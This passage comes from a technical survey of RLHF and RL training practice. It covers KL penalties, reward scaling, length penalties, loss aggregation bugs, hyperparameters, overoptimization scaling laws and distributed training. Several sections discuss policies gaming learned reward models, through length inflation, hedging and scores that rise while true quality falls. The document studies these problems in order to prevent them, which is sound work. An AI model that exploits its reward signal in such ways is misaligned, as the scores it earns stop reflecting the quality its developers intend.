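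Liu and colleagues defend the KL penalty for long training runs, citing ProRL, a method that keeps $k_2$ in the loss and periodically resets the reference policy. They say the resets eliminated the decline in performance that had led others to drop the penalty, while the penalty still prevented overfitting.

The case for dropping the KL penalty is stronger with verifiable rewards, because a correct answer to a mathematics problem is correct however far the policy has moved. A learned reward model becomes less reliable as the policy drifts, so without the penalty a rising score may mean only that the policy has found answers that the reward model scores too highly.

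DeepSeek's experience fits this distinction. *DeepSeek-V3.2* combines rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks with a generative reward model for general tasks in one training stage. DeepSeek found that the best penalty strength differed between domains, and that mathematics could do better with a weak penalty or none. Even in mathematics, a policy can keep getting correct answers while its writing gets worse, because the checker doesn't assess the writing. DeepSeek guarded against one form of this problem with a separate reward for language consistency.

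## Implementation details that change the result

Two programs can implement the same equations and still produce different models, because the equations don't specify how to scale rewards, what to do with unfinished answers or what to divide the loss by. Mistakes in these choices rarely crash a run. The loss still falls and the reward still rises, and the only symptom may be answers that never stop or keep getting longer.

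### What two early studies tested

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt OpenAI's 2020 summarization experiment from scratch and documented 25 implementation details. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on a learned reward, using four random seeds per size and a single learning rate. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the best 6.9-billion-parameter model beat the human-written summaries nearly 80% of the time. Two of the 1-billion-parameter models reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats from the reference model. Their summaries ran words together and won less than 20% of the time, although their penalized reward was higher.

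The reproduction shows that the listed details work together, but not which of them are necessary. Reward whitening was the only PPO detail the team tested by training with and without it. The team took the others from OpenAI's code or justified them by argument.

Zheng and colleagues tested more details separately for *Secrets of RLHF*, using a learned reward and mostly Chinese prompts:

| Detail | Effect on training |
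|---|---|
| Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation | No clear change |
| Normalizing and clipping rewards | Steadier, though tight limits may only delay collapse |
| Normalizing and clipping advantages | Similar, but harder to tune |
| KL penalty of 0.05 per token | Critical for long runs |
| Bonus for varied token choices (entropy bonus) | Failed when one threshold changed by 10% |
| Clipping the gradient's overall size | No clear change |

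The PPO-max recipe normalizes and clips rewards using running statistics, then adds the KL penalty. It also pretrains the critic, clips gradients and the value loss, reuses few old samples, and mixes in pretraining text. Training was stable for 10,000 steps. On English prompts, people preferred the PPO-max model's answers to the supervised model's by 62% to 5% for harmlessness and 44% to 30% for helpfulness.

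The team judged each detail by its training curves, so the table provides evidence about stability but little about answer quality. They also found that some changes to advantages and the value loss worked against each other, and they advise against combining such adjustments.

### Centre the scores before adding fixed penalties

Like the InstructGPT team, Huang and colleagues shifted the reward scores so that the human-written answers averaged zero. A developer can do the same with the starting policy's answers. The shift matters when the code combines scores with fixed numbers, such as a reward of −1 for an unfinished answer. Otherwise, it doesn't change the optimum, and a group baseline cancels it.

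Rufus-Air's reward model gave the preferred answers in HH-RLHF an average score of −4.23. If a policy's finished answers scored about the same, giving unfinished answers a score of −1 would reward the policy for never finishing. The symptom would be a rising reward while more and more answers hit the length limit.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that TRL, Hugging Face's open training library, has a setting that penalizes a reward model during training if its scores don't average zero. The average on the policy's answers is still worth checking, because those answers may score quite differently. Shifting every score in the dataset by the same amount also doesn't remove the offset specific to each prompt.

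### Check what normalization does to the objective

Two programs that both "scale rewards" can have different objectives, depending on whether they scale before or after subtracting the KL penalty. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 4 and $\beta$ is 0.02. Dividing the scores by 4 and then subtracting the penalty has the same optimum as using the original scores with $\beta = 0.08$. Dividing after subtracting the penalty doesn't change the optimum and mostly acts like a change in learning rate.

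Clipping reward scores discards information. Zheng and colleagues tried several limits, including ±0.3. If normalized scores are roughly normally distributed, that limit gives about three quarters of answers one of two values, so a good answer and an excellent one can get the same reward. Looser limits led to higher rewards late in training but not necessarily to answers people preferred. Zheng and colleagues suggest combining a loose limit with other constraints.

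Whitening subtracts the mean of a batch and divides by its standard deviation. PPO code commonly whitens advantages. Some code also whitens the per-token rewards, and the version Huang and colleagues reproduce adds the original mean back afterwards. For a token reward $v$ with batch mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the result is

$$\frac{v - \mu}{\sigma} + \mu = \frac{v}{\sigma} + \mu\Big(1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big).$$

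The last term is the same for every token, so it acts as an implicit length penalty. If every answer has 50 tokens and earns a reward of 4 at the last token only, then $\mu = 0.08$ and $\sigma = 0.56$, and the term subtracts 0.063 per token. Ten extra tokens then have the same effect as losing 0.35 points of the original score. If the average token reward were negative, the same code would reward longer answers.

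This may explain the result of the whitening test. Whitening made summaries shorter and lowered their win rate, but summaries of equal length did about equally well with and without it.

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) compared ways to normalize rewards in methods without a critic, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. The most robust choice was to subtract the group's mean and divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This should suit preference rewards too, because subtracting the group's mean removes each prompt's offset.

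### Subtract length penalties instead of multiplying

A learned reward can score answers higher just for being longer. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on HH-RLHF, using a reward learned from demonstrations. The reward gave length a positive weight, and when the reward was frozen, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. Refitting the reward during training kept the average near 648 tokens.

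The usual remedy is an explicit penalty, but where correct answers are short, a developer can set a hard length limit instead. For mathematics and science questions, Reflection capped most of Beam's answers at 200 characters to prevent hedging and other kinds of reward hacking.

Chang and colleagues gave Rufus-Air a linear length penalty that lowers an overlong answer's score only if the score is positive. A penalty that shrinks scores toward zero needs this exemption, because moving a score from −4 to −3 would reward the extra length. But the exemption makes the penalty depend on where zero falls, which is arbitrary. Dividing the score by the length, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide* lists as a correction, has a similar problem with negative scores. A score of −4 becomes −0.04 over 100 tokens and −0.02 over 200, so the longer answer scores higher. Subtracting an amount that grows with length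 works wherever the zero point is.

A milder penalty applies only near the length limit. *FLOORA* (2026) gives a formula adapted from DAPO. With a limit of 1,000 tokens and a window of 200, the penalty is zero up to 800 tokens, −0.5 at 900 and −1 at 1,000 or more. This discourages responses that reach the limit without favoring short responses in general.

Stronger length penalties can reduce accuracy. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), the reward was the share of rubric items satisfied. A penalty that started at 8,000 tokens and removed the entire reward beyond 16,000 made reasoning much shorter, but the score on a benchmark of learning from supplied documents fell from 24.6 to 20.9.

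*ERR+* (2026) compares each answer's length with the rest of its group, so that hard problems can have longer answers. It standardizes the lengths and then applies a tanh function, which is meant to stop one answer at the token limit from hiding the differences among the others. The tanh limits the outlier's score, but standardizing has already made the other values nearly equal. For lengths of 100, 120, 140 and 4,000 tokens, with tanh's sensitivity set to 1, the first three answers get efficiency scores of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51. Ranking the lengths would avoid this problem.

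### Decide what an unfinished answer earns

A reward model can output a number at any token, but it is trained only on its output at the end-of-sequence (EOS) token that closes an answer. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the output was 0.65 at the EOS token, 0.24 one token earlier and −4.63 four tokens earlier. Code that reads the output at the wrong position will still run, but it will train the policy on meaningless rewards.

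Huang and colleagues score only answers that contain an EOS token and give the rest a score of −1. Lambert recommends the same approach, because truncated answers get unpredictable scores. The penalty also trains the policy to finish within the length limit.

The alternative is to mask truncated answers so they add nothing to the loss. Rufus-Air's reasoning and coding stages did this so that a promising solution wouldn't count as a failure just because it reached the length limit. For the search agent, the team instead gave a reward of −0.1 for using up the budget without a final answer.

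Masking truncated answers can remove the incentive to finish. Let $P$ be the probability that the policy finishes an answer and $m$ the average reward of its finished answers. If truncated answers are also left out of the baseline, the expected gradient is $P\,\nabla m$, which has no term that encourages finishing. The policy can even raise $m$ by running past the length limit when an attempt is failing, because truncated answers do not count toward $m$. If truncated answers stay in the baseline with a reward of zero, the gradient gains the term $m(1-P)\,\nabla P$, which encourages finishing when $m$ is positive.

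The share of truncated answers is therefore worth tracking. When it rose during Rufus-Air's coding stage, Chang and colleagues doubled the limit from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues found that masking improved accuracy on short and medium-length reasoning but helped little on very long reasoning. For ordinary chat, where few good answers need the full limit, a penalty seems the better default.

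### Mask the padding, not the ending

Software pads the shorter answers in a batch with extra tokens and masks these from the loss. Many programs use the end-of-sequence (EOS) token as padding, so the mask can also cover the EOS token that ends the answer. If it does, the model never learns to stop. According to *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), TRL's supervised trainer had this bug when users chose the same token for both purposes, as the library's own examples did. Huang and colleagues avoid it with a separate padding token.

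The mask should also cover the prompt and, for agents, any tool output. The policy didn't sample that text, so the policy gradient shouldn't make it more or less likely.

In multi-turn training, converting the conversation to text and back to tokens can split the same words differently. The recorded log-probabilities then no longer match the tokens in the sequence. Chang and colleagues avoid this by storing the token IDs as the policy produces them.

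The padding side matters much less if the attention mask is correct. Prompts need left padding for generation, while reward-model training usually uses right padding. Switching sides changed the average score from Huang and colleagues' largest reward model by about 0.0005.

### Turn off dropout

Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training, so two passes over the same tokens give different log-probabilities. This adds noise to the KL penalty and moves the importance ratios away from 1 before any update. A difference of about 0.18 nats is enough to push a token's ratio past PPO's usual upper clipping limit of 1.2.

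Huang and colleagues turned dropout off in all three training stages but didn't measure the effect. It is easy to detect whether dropout is distorting the probability ratios, because every ratio should be 1 before the first update on a fresh batch, apart from small numerical differences between the generation and training software.

### Choose what the loss divides by

Each token contributes a term to the loss, and the code has to combine these terms into one number. Lambert works through a batch with one answer of four tokens and one of seven, where every token has an advantage of 2 and a ratio of 1. The entries below are the sizes of the gradients with respect to the ratios:

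| Averaging | Each token, short answer | Each token, long answer | Total, short | Total, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per answer (original GRPO) | 0.250 | 0.143 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Per token (DAPO) | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.73 | 1.27 |
| Fixed length of 7 (Dr. GRPO) | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.57 | 1.00 |

Averaging per answer gives both answers equal weight, which sounds fair but changes the objective. With a fixed baseline $b$, the policy gradient is now the gradient of

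$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R(x,y) - b}{|y|}\right],$$

so the policy maximizes advantage per token. An above-average answer does better by being short, and a below-average one does better by being long, because extra tokens dilute the blame. The typical symptom is that wrong answers keep growing.

Dr. GRPO and DAPO both remove this bias by weighting all tokens in a batch equally. Dividing by a fixed constant gives the correct gradient up to a constant factor. Averaging over all tokens in the batch gives the same direction within that batch, but shrinks the update when the batch contains long answers.

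The bias can also make good answers too short. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) trains a model to list the objects in crowded images. Early in training, shorter lists were more likely to have positive advantages, and averaging per answer pushed the model toward listing fewer objects. The team switched to a fixed divisor.

Token averaging can give positive and negative advantages unequal weight. Suppose the short answer is right, with an advantage of +1, and the long one is wrong, with an advantage of −1. The short answer's tokens then carry 4/11 of the weight and the long answer's carry 7/11, even though the advantages sum to zero. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) criticizes this imbalance as a bias, but it also objects to giving every answer equal weight.

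I think the imbalance is mostly noise. The gradient of a sampled token's log-probability averages to zero, so surplus weight on one side cancels out over many batches. But the noise can be severe when lengths vary widely. *EviRover* (2026) points out that a few very long attempts can then dominate an update. Chang and colleagues therefore kept per-answer averaging for their search agent, whose attempts ran from 30,000 to 100,000 tokens.

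Liu and colleagues found that token averaging helped base models but made little difference to already aligned models. The aligned models gained only about 2% from reinforcement learning in the baseline runs, so differences between settings would have been hard to detect.

In agent training, software may split one attempt into several training samples. Averaging per sample then gives more weight to attempts that were split into more samples. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) recommends pooling all of an attempt's tokens before averaging.

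These results come mainly from reasoning and agent tasks, not preference training. For chat answers of moderate length, a fixed divisor is a reasonable default because it keeps the intended objective and no single answer is long enough to dominate the batch gradient.

### Run two answers through the loss by hand

A library may not compute the average its settings describe. If a batch doesn't fit in memory, the software splits it into smaller pieces and combines the results. If it averages within each piece before combining them, every piece counts equally, regardless of how many tokens it contains. When the four-token and seven-token answers are in separate pieces, token averaging becomes per-answer averaging, and the gradients are 0.250 and 0.143 instead of 0.182.

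*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found this error in the supervised training code of three widely used open libraries: OpenRLHF, Llama-Factory and early versions of verl. Fixing it measurably improved results, but less than fixing a separate optimizer bug did. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* notes that developers have patched this kind of error several times, but it has returned. It also describes a bug in Hugging Face's Transformers library that made the gradient norm grow with the number of pieces.

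*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports another bug, in TRL's version of GRPO. Under one setting, the code corrected the KL penalty with a single average ratio for the whole answer instead of a ratio for each token, but the training loss still fell normally.

A small test catches several of these errors. It runs the code on the two answers above with known advantages and compares the gradients with the table. It then puts the answers in separate pieces, and on separate machines, and checks that the gradients don't change. Padding and prompt tokens should get a gradient of exactly zero, and the EOS token should not.

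## Choosing hyperparameters and spending compute

Even when the code computes the intended gradient, a developer must choose about a dozen hyperparameters. Chang and colleagues complain that reports on open models seldom disclose the details another team would need. Their own Rufus-Air report lists many of these details for three stages with learned or judged rewards. The last column of the table below gives the nearly complete settings of an older PPO run from *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

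| | Rufus-Air, preference stage (2026) | Rufus-Air, instruction following (2026) | Rufus-Air, search agent (2026) | Ivison and colleagues (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Scalar reward model | AI judge with rubrics | AI judge with known answers | Scalar reward model |
| Policy parameters | 106B, 12B active | 106B, 12B active | 106B, 12B active | 13B |
| Learning rate | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ |
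| Prompts per batch | 768 | 256 | 32 | 64 |
| Answers per prompt | 5 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| Updates per batch | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Clip range | – | – | – | 0.2 |
| $\beta$ | – | – | 0.001 | 0.05 or 0.0325 |
| Sampling temperature | – | – | – | 0.7 |
| Token limit | 30,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 per turn | 1,024 |
| Run length | 29 batches | – | 40 batches | About 950 batches |

(A dash marks a setting that the Rufus-Air configuration table does not list.)

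The learning rates differ by a factor of three, but the run lengths differ by a factor of more than 30. An Adam update moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at most. At the same learning rate, the 58 updates of Rufus-Air's preference stage could therefore move a weight by about $6 \times 10^{-5}$, while the 950 updates of the older run could move it by nearly $10^{-3}$. Rufus-Air's run still generated more answers, about 111,000 compared with 61,000.

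Some settings make others irrelevant. For example, clipping never occurs with one update per batch, so the clip range of 0.2 in the last column made no difference.

### Batch size, answers and updates

Generation took more than 95% of the training time in Ivison and colleagues' PPO runs. They tried to save time by sampling more answers at once, while keeping the total number of updates the same:

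| Prompts per batch | Answers per prompt | Updates per batch | Hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 60 | 61.7 |
| 512 | 1 | 8 | 12 | 61.1 |
| 512 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 61.1 |
| 256 | 4 | 4 | 32 | 61.4 |

The larger batches at first destabilized training badly because the critic could not keep up. The team fixed this by recomputing log-probabilities and the critic's predictions just before each update. This also resets every importance ratio to 1, so later updates in a batch don't correct for the answers coming from a slightly older policy. Losing 0.6 points for a fivefold speedup looks worthwhile for pilot runs, though the team kept the small batch for its main experiments.

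Making several passes over each batch of answers destabilized PPO. Going through the prompts more than once did not improve results and sometimes made training collapse.

### How far the policy should move

The learning rate, the run length and $\beta$ all affect how far the policy drifts from the reference model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes with this drift. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the standard for true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 pairs labeled by the large model. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one.

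Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in true reward followed

$$R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d),$$

with $a$ and $b$ fitted separately for each method. Roughly, $a$ measures how fast quality improves, and $b$ how fast errors in the learned reward eat into the gain. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ for reinforcement learning and at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-$n$. The share of the peak gain at other divergences then doesn't depend on $a$ or $b$:

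| KL relative to the best value | ¼ | ½ | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 85% | 95% | 100% | 92% | 61% |
| Best-of-$n$ | 75% | 91% | 100% | 83% | 0% |

So a developer doesn't need to find the best divergence exactly. Missing it by a factor of two loses less than a tenth of the gain under reinforcement learning, and stopping too early loses less than stopping too late by the same factor.

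The best-of-$n$ formula is better supported. Gao and colleagues chose it from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then used it to predict results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula can't be correct near the start, where its slope is infinite. PPO also needed much more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so a safe divergence for one method is a poor guide to a safe divergence for the other.

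In most of these runs, $\beta$ was zero. When the team added a KL penalty, true reward still depended only on the divergence the policy reached, so the penalty worked like early stopping. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to other hyperparameters, but where it holds, choosing $\beta$ and choosing a checkpoint are both ways to set that divergence.

### Larger reward models and smaller penalties

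Under reinforcement learning, $b$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew, while $a$ stayed about the same. Small changes in $b$ matter a lot because it appears in an exponent. With invented values of $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, the peak is at 55 nats. Lowering $b$ to 0.9 moves the peak to 106 nats and raises the gain there by 26%.

A better reward model should therefore allow a weaker penalty, and Ivison and colleagues found this. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model, they used $\beta = 0.05$, and average performance dropped sharply at lower values. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, they could reduce $\beta$ to 0.0325 and got better results than with the smaller model at any setting.

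Part of this change could come from the scale of the rewards, which the team didn't normalize. If the larger model's scores were less spread out, a lower $\beta$ would only keep the effective penalty the same. The smaller model's greater sensitivity to $\beta$ is harder to explain this way, and it fits Gao and colleagues' curves.

The best $\beta$ also depended on the test. The lowest $\beta$ tried gave the highest win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which GPT-4 judges, but lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics. The reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences, so AlpacaEval 2 partly measured the same thing as the reward. Anyone who chooses $\beta$ using a single AI-judged benchmark is likely to set it too low.

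Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between the learned and true rewards was nearly the same for both policies.

### What later work confirmed and revised

DPO and similar methods also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4 win rates as a proxy for true reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic fit.

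The 2022 study found no clean formula for how much preference data is needed. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Making four passes over the same data didn't help, but using four times as much data helped substantially.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They model possible answers as having independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, no method can gain more than

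$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term reproduces the square-root growth that Gao and colleagues saw. The second says that beyond a divergence of about $\log(2pM)$, moving further cannot help, because the data don't contain enough information to pick better answers. With $p = 1$, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons moves that limit from 8.7 to 13.3 nats and raises the maximum gain by only 24%.

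Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest model, the best achievable gain grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, with an $R^2$ of 0.992. Plain $\log M$ fit almost as well (0.990), but $\sqrt{M}$ (0.803) and $M$ (0.571) clearly didn't fit. Adding more labels of the same kind therefore brings quickly diminishing returns. The formula is less useful for setting a PPO run's target divergence, because the experiments tested best-of-$n$ and reweighted samples rather than trained policies, and PPO needs much more KL for the same gain.

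### What more compute buys with a learned reward

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than 20 models to see which uses of compute improve results. They trained their reward model on both human preferences and solutions labeled correct or incorrect, and most of their tests measured reasoning. The scores below are averages over five benchmarks for a 9-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO. Its average before PPO was 50.7.

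| | 9B reward model | 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 answers per prompt | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| 16 answers per prompt | 53.0 | 53.6 |

Quadrupling the number of answers per prompt added 0.7 points with the small reward model and 0.1 with the large one. Using the large reward model with four answers per prompt added 1.2 points. This probably took much less compute than quadrupling the answers, because the policy has to generate and train on each extra answer. The team recommends four to eight answers per prompt.

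These gains didn't carry over to open-ended chat. On AlignBench, the smaller reward model produced better results than the larger one, and performance dropped markedly with 16 answers. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger model overfitted noise in the preference labels.

With more than 200,000 prompts available, reward rose steadily as training continued, but benchmark scores improved early and then levelled off. Larger policies gained less from the same 32-billion-parameter reward model. The average improvement on reasoning fell from 4.4% at 9 billion parameters to 1.9% at 200 billion. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' result, although a policy that starts stronger also has less room to improve on a fixed benchmark.

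Adding more prompts can make results worse. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which describes a method for selecting training prompts called Pre-PPO, raising the share of newly collected data from 10% to 20% or 50% noticeably lowered performance. The paper attributes the drop to a shortage of good prompts.

Another reason may be that reward models score answers to unfamiliar prompts inaccurately. When Ivison and colleagues used prompts from a grade-school mathematics dataset, training with a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised accuracy on that dataset's test from 46% to 62%. A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained only on general preference data gave worse results with the mathematics prompts than with prompts from its own training data. Developers should check that the reward model can rank answers to new prompts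 before adding them.

### Saturating curves with verifiable rewards

Returns look more predictable when a program checks the answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on training with verifiable rewards, mostly for an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The pass rate on held-out problems followed an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute $C$:

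$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which a run reaches half its possible gain, and $B$ is the steepness of the curve. With $B = 2$, a run reaches 80% of its possible gain at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 94% at four times $C_{\text{mid}}$. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run closely predicted the run's performance at 100,000 GPU-hours.

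Extra compute past the useful range brings no benefit with a reliable checker, but it makes the policy worse with a flawed reward model, as in Gao and colleagues' curves.

Some settings changed the performance that training eventually reached, while others changed only how quickly it got there. Larger batches and longer answers slowed improvement at first but led to better final performance, so anyone relying on a short comparison would have chosen the wrong setting. With the total batch fixed, using 8, 16, 24 or 32 answers per prompt made almost no difference. The method of normalizing advantages also made almost no difference, though it did matter in Rufus-Air's search stage, where a noisy judge supplied the reward.

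Increasing model size also raised the performance ceiling. A mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute that the smaller model used. This doesn't contradict Hou and colleagues, who measured how much each policy improved rather than its final performance.

A follow-up, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), argues that most runs stop long before the plateau and that a straight line in $\log C$ is enough. The line and the S-curve both fitted its data with an average $R^2$ above 0.99. Both predicted mathematics results reliably up to twice the compute used for fitting, but predicted coding and planning results less well. The middle of an S-curve is nearly straight, so a good fit there can't show where the plateau is. Reflection reports no plateau in Beam's training.

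### Which differences are real

Khatri and colleagues ran their final recipe three times and found that the fitted ceiling varied by about ±0.02. Computing the model's output layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling of their baseline from 0.52 to 0.61, far more than that variation. The same change made little difference in the final recipe for the 8-billion-parameter model, so a setting's measured effect can depend on what other problems the recipe has.

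Many papers on preference training claim improvements of a point or less, but few repeat their runs often enough to support the claim. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of one point, detecting a true one-point gain 80% of the time takes about 16 runs of each version. Results from small models can vary far more than that. In Huang and colleagues' reproduction, two of the four 1-billion-parameter runs failed.

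The larger effects come from the data. In experiments by Ivison and colleagues using PPO and the same starting model, switching from preferences collected on Stack Exchange to the synthetic UltraFeedback dataset raised the average score from 57.3 to 62.2. The 70-billion-parameter reward model added another 0.6 points.

### An order for tuning

No study here tests one tuning order against another, but the results suggest this one:

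1. Choose the preference data and reward model, and check the reward model on the policy's own answers.
2. Fix the answer limit and the scale of the rewards. Changing either later changes what $\beta$ means or how much the policy drifts.
3. Set the batch. Four to eight answers per prompt and one or two updates per batch are reasonable starting points, with as many prompts as the hardware can handle efficiently.
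4. Try learning rates about a factor of three apart, centred on $10^{-6}$ for full training.
5. Choose $\beta$ and the stopping point together, using people or a judge that had no part in the reward. Steps of a factor of two in $\beta$ are fine enough for a first search, given how flat the peak is.

The clip range and the critic's $\lambda$ can usually stay at their defaults until a run shows a specific problem.

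The learning rate needs a new search when training low-rank adapters, which save memory by freezing each weight matrix $W$ and learning a small correction:

$$W + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A.$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices of rank $r$, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. $B$ starts at zero and $A$ at small random values, typically around 0.009 for a matrix with 4,096 inputs. The first Adam update changes each entry of $B$ by about the learning rate $\eta$. With $r = \alpha = 32$, each entry of the full matrix then changes by about $\sqrt{32} \times 0.009\,\eta \approx 0.05\,\eta$, compared with $\eta$ in full training. A learning-rate search for adapters should therefore start higher, perhaps at ten times the usual rate for full training. The 0.05 ratio depends on $r$ and $\alpha$ and changes as $B$ grows.

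### Cheaper searches

Fitting a curve to the first half of a run can save the compute the second half would use, but only if the curve tracks real quality. With a learned reward, this requires fitting the curve to independent ratings of saved checkpoints instead of the training score.

Some experiments can be run on small models instead of large ones. In the Pre-PPO experiments, a large model trained on prompts selected with a small model clearly beat the baseline. Reflection's method predicts gains from the spread of scores within a group, and it needs only answers sampled at the start of training.

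A developer can also preview the effect of $\beta$ without training anything. Aouad and colleagues sampled 8,192 answers per prompt from the reference model and weighted each in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$, which approximates the optimal policy for that $\beta$. Scoring the same answers with a trusted judge shows which $\beta$ gives the highest true quality, and trying another $\beta$ only requires new weights. The preview only covers policies close to the reference model, because weights on 8,192 answers can't produce a divergence above $\log 8{,}192$, or about 9 nats. The DPO policies in Song and colleagues' summarization experiment drifted 27 to 45 nats.

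Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared 14 training frameworks in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* and found that 13 had tools for managing a run's configuration, but only three had tools for planning its compute.

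## Running generation and training on many machines

Generating an answer takes much longer than training on it, because a model writes tokens one at a time but can process a finished answer all at once. Suppose a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB on a GPU that can read 3 terabytes of memory per second and perform 400 trillion operations per second. Each new token requires reading all the weights, which takes 4.7 milliseconds, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes at least 4.7 seconds. Computing the token probabilities for the finished answer takes about 14 trillion operations, or 0.035 seconds, and computing the gradient takes roughly twice as long as that.

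An inference engine, the software that generates answers, narrows this gap by writing many answers at once, using each read of the weights for all of them. Memory limits how many it can write at once, since every unfinished answer needs space for its cached attention states. Uneven lengths cause further delay. Reflection reports that in Beam's agent training, the median rollout took about 12 minutes, but roughly 2% took more than an hour. A batch of 512 such rollouts would almost certainly include a slow one, and if training had to wait for it, most of the hardware would sit idle.

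### Sharing or splitting the GPUs

Most systems pair an inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, with a separate training engine, such as FSDP or Megatron. The two can take turns on the same GPUs, which gives every GPU work during both generation and training. But at each switch, the software has to free memory and rearrange the weights, because the engines divide the model among GPUs differently.

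Alternatively, each engine gets its own GPUs. A developer can then size each group separately, but one group is idle while the other runs unless the phases overlap. The new weights, about a terabyte for Beam, also have to cross the network after every update. Reflection's inference servers copy the weights directly from the training GPUs' memory, which avoids writing them to disk first.

Three widely used open frameworks combine these pieces differently:

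| | Generation | Training | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF | vLLM | DeepSpeed | Separate GPUs for each model, or shared |
| verl | vLLM or SGLang | FSDP or Megatron | Usually shared, with weights rearranged between phases |
| slime | SGLang | Megatron | Shared or separate, with a data buffer between the engines |

verl is the open version of HybridFlow, a system that Sheng and colleagues described in 2025. One central program defines the algorithm, and each model runs on its own group of processes. They measured throughput 1.5 to 20.6 times that of earlier systems, including OpenRLHF. OpenRLHF's developers later reported that their framework ran 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast as its competitors. Each team tested particular versions of its rivals, so these figures are a poor guide to which framework is faster today.

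Features may matter more than speed for a team that trains on preferences. The RLOps survey by Zhang and colleagues found that all three frameworks have tools for running rollouts efficiently, keeping the policy consistent between the generation and training engines, and recovering from failures. But none of the 14 frameworks surveyed has tools for managing learned reward models, such as calibrating their scores or tracking their uncertainty.

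### Training while answers are still being written

Asynchronous training, which some of the KL experiments used, runs generation and training at the same time so that neither group of GPUs has to wait. The drawback is staleness, the number of updates between the policy that generated an answer and the policy being trained on it.

The most direct evidence with learned rewards comes from Noukhovitch and colleagues' *Asynchronous RLHF* (2025). They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chatbot about 40% faster than a synchronous run, with the same final performance. In their tests, quality fell as the answers grew staler. Staleness hurt an online version of DPO less than the other losses they compared, and it hurt larger policies less than smaller ones.

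Importance ratios can correct for staleness, and the effective sample size measures how much a few large ratios dominate the update. For answers with weights $w_i$, it is

$$\frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If 100 answers have equal weights, the effective sample size is 100. If one answer has a weight of 10 and the other 99 have weights of 0.91, it drops to 55.

In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a falling effective sample size reliably predicts noisier gradients. Their method lowers the learning rate as the effective sample size falls and uses a baseline designed for old data. On mathematics, reasoning and tool-use tasks, training stayed stable with answers up to 128 steps old.

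### Removing the wait for a group

GRPO and RLOO add another delay because they can't compute an advantage until every answer in the group is finished, and the answers that finish early go stale in the meantime. If 2% of answers take more than an hour, 28% of groups of 16 contain at least one of them.

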